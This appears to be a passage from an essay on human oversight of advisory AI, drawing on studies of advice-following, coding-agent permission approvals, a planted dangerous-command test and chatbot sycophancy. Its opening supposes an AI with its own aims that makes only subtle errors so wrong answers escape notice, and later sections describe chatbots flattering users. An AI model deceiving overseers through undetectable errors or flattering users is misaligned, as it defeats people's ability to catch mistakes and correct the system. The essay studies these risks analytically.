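Recommendations can serve an aim even when people rarely follow them. Doctors prescribed an extended-release opioid after fewer than one in 200 of Practice Fusion's pain alerts, yet the alerts probably served Purdue's aim of selling more of the drug.

The rates at which people catch mistakes in maps and drug alerts would be misleading for an AI that only answers questions but has aims of its own, because those mistakes are not selected to escape notice. Suppose people catch 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones. If a machine makes equal numbers of each, people catch 50% overall. An AI that aimed to get a wrong answer accepted would make only subtle errors, and people would catch 10% of them.

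### Delegating on purpose

A defender of oracles can object that following advice is not the same as giving up control. Drivers who choose their destination, knowingly leave the route to a device and can stop at any time still exercise control at a higher level. Taxi passengers do the same, and few would want to approve every turn.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, likewise do not consider deference harmful in itself. They studied whether conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, could disempower users, by which they mean leading them to hold false beliefs, or to make judgments or take actions that do not fit their own values. Someone who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill but, in their view, has not been disempowered.

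People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on their computers, approve 97% of its requests to carry out individual actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste, like many of the departures that drivers make from recommended routes, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors. But it shows that people who approve almost every action can still be making decisions about the work.

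Choosing the goal helps only if people can see errors in time to correct them. On most car journeys they can, because a driver who takes a wrong turn loses a few minutes and goes back. The objection is therefore convincing for most everyday navigation. It fails when the user notices the mistake too late to prevent the harm. Paxson had no reason to stop until he was close to the gap, and the crew at Cali noticed their error only after flying off course. Likewise, a programmer can approve a sensible plan to tidy up a project without realising that one command will delete the wrong folder.

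Anyone who raises this objection also accepts part of the argument, because someone we delegate a task to is an agent in the ordinary sense of the word, even if we chose the task and can dismiss them.

### How often people act on chatbot advice

The clearest figure comes from a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Of those who discussed a personal matter, such as their health, with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked participants two weeks after the conversation, and the rate was 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations.

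The 75% is a share of people, not of pieces of advice, and it depends on what they remembered and were willing to admit. It includes anyone who already intended to do what GPT-4o suggested, and it doesn't show how often people would reject bad advice. The lower rate for serious matters could mean people are more careful when more is at stake. But a major change, such as leaving a job, is also harder to make within two weeks.

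TribLive reports a survey by KFF, an American health policy organisation, on whether adults who had used AI for health advice followed up with a doctor or other professional. It found that 58% did so for physical health and 42% for mental health. These figures do not show how many people acted on the AI's advice, since some of those who did not follow up may have ignored it or had only a minor question.

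Some people act on information from AI by skipping a visit to the doctor. In a Gallup poll, 14% said they had done this, according to FOX 5 NY's *AI shaping our health care decisions*. The report describes this as a share of everyone polled, but it may cover only people who had used AI for health questions. Skipping the visit may have been sensible, but the doctor was the person most likely to notice a wrong answer.

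Sharma and colleagues used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, without showing researchers the text, rather than asking people what they had done. In some conversations, users asked what to write to a romantic partner, apparently sent the AI's messages word for word, and kept coming back for more. A few later expressed regret, in phrases such as "it wasn't me".

The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. This figure measures potential rather than actual harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. It also doesn't measure how often people follow advice, since they may do so in thousands of ordinary conversations that contain nothing for the software to flag.

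Gwern predicts that people will check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment in which people used a chatbot over several sessions, offers slight support. Participants became more likely to take the chatbot's advice, but the increase per session was very small (a standardised effect of 0.08). In the first session, they took less advice from the two personalised versions than from the ordinary one.

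### Approving a coding agent's actions

Coding agents provide better data because the software records each permission request and the user's response. But the 97% approval rate alone is a poor measure of safety. If 3% of the requests are dangerous, users could be rejecting exactly those, or approving all of them and rejecting only harmless ones.

Anthropic commissioned a test in which 1,053 paid testers each worked on a coding task. Partway through, the test replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

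The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer at work. Each saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who had already answered 50 requests may have been the fastest to click. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the figures to support replacing most permission requests with an automatic check. Even so, the testers approved dangerous commands more often than Skitka's students followed wrong directives.

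Many users had already stopped reviewing each command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests, and in August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. As Gwern expected, the agent now carries out most actions without asking, where it used to propose each one and wait.

### Answers that people cannot check

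Drivers can compare a route with the road, and nurses can look up a dose, but people often ask an AI about things they know little about and have nothing to compare the answer with. It may then be safest to admit they don't know, but AI advice seems to discourage this. In the third study of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), with 863 participants, wrong advice made people about 30 percentage points less likely to withhold judgment and lowered the share of questions they got right by 17 points. When they had a stake in being accurate, that share fell by 11 points instead, but they were no more willing to say they didn't know.

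Expertise helps, but only to a point. Physicians trained to evaluate AI output still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors than when it did not. If an AI knows more than any expert, it could give answers that nobody can judge directly.

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. A lock's combination can take hours to find but only seconds to try, and Gwern notes that some mathematical problems are similar. Even an oracle that people have no reason to trust could be useful for such problems, because they can test its answers without relying on it.

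Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which navigation devices do not. Fortune (2026) describes a Stanford study, published in *Science*, in which AI models responding to social questions affirmed users 49% more often than people did. Most of the 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that users rated conversations more favorably when they had a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment.

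Flattery from a chatbot weakens the check that its user provides. A driver who expects to go north and is told to go south has a reason to look at the map, but a user who wrongly believes a friend has behaved badly, and whose chatbot agrees, sees no conflict to investigate. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had a similar problem when the positions they plotted from the faulty GPS receiver matched the display.

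In other ways, an AI that answers questions could be easier to check than a navigation device. Users can ask it for its reasons, although doctors have sometimes accepted wrong answers because the sources seemed to support them. The system that Bengio and colleagues propose would also give a probability with each answer, so people could focus on checking the doubtful ones. A warning that the map might be out of date could have made Paxson slow down, but only if the system had detected the uncertainty.
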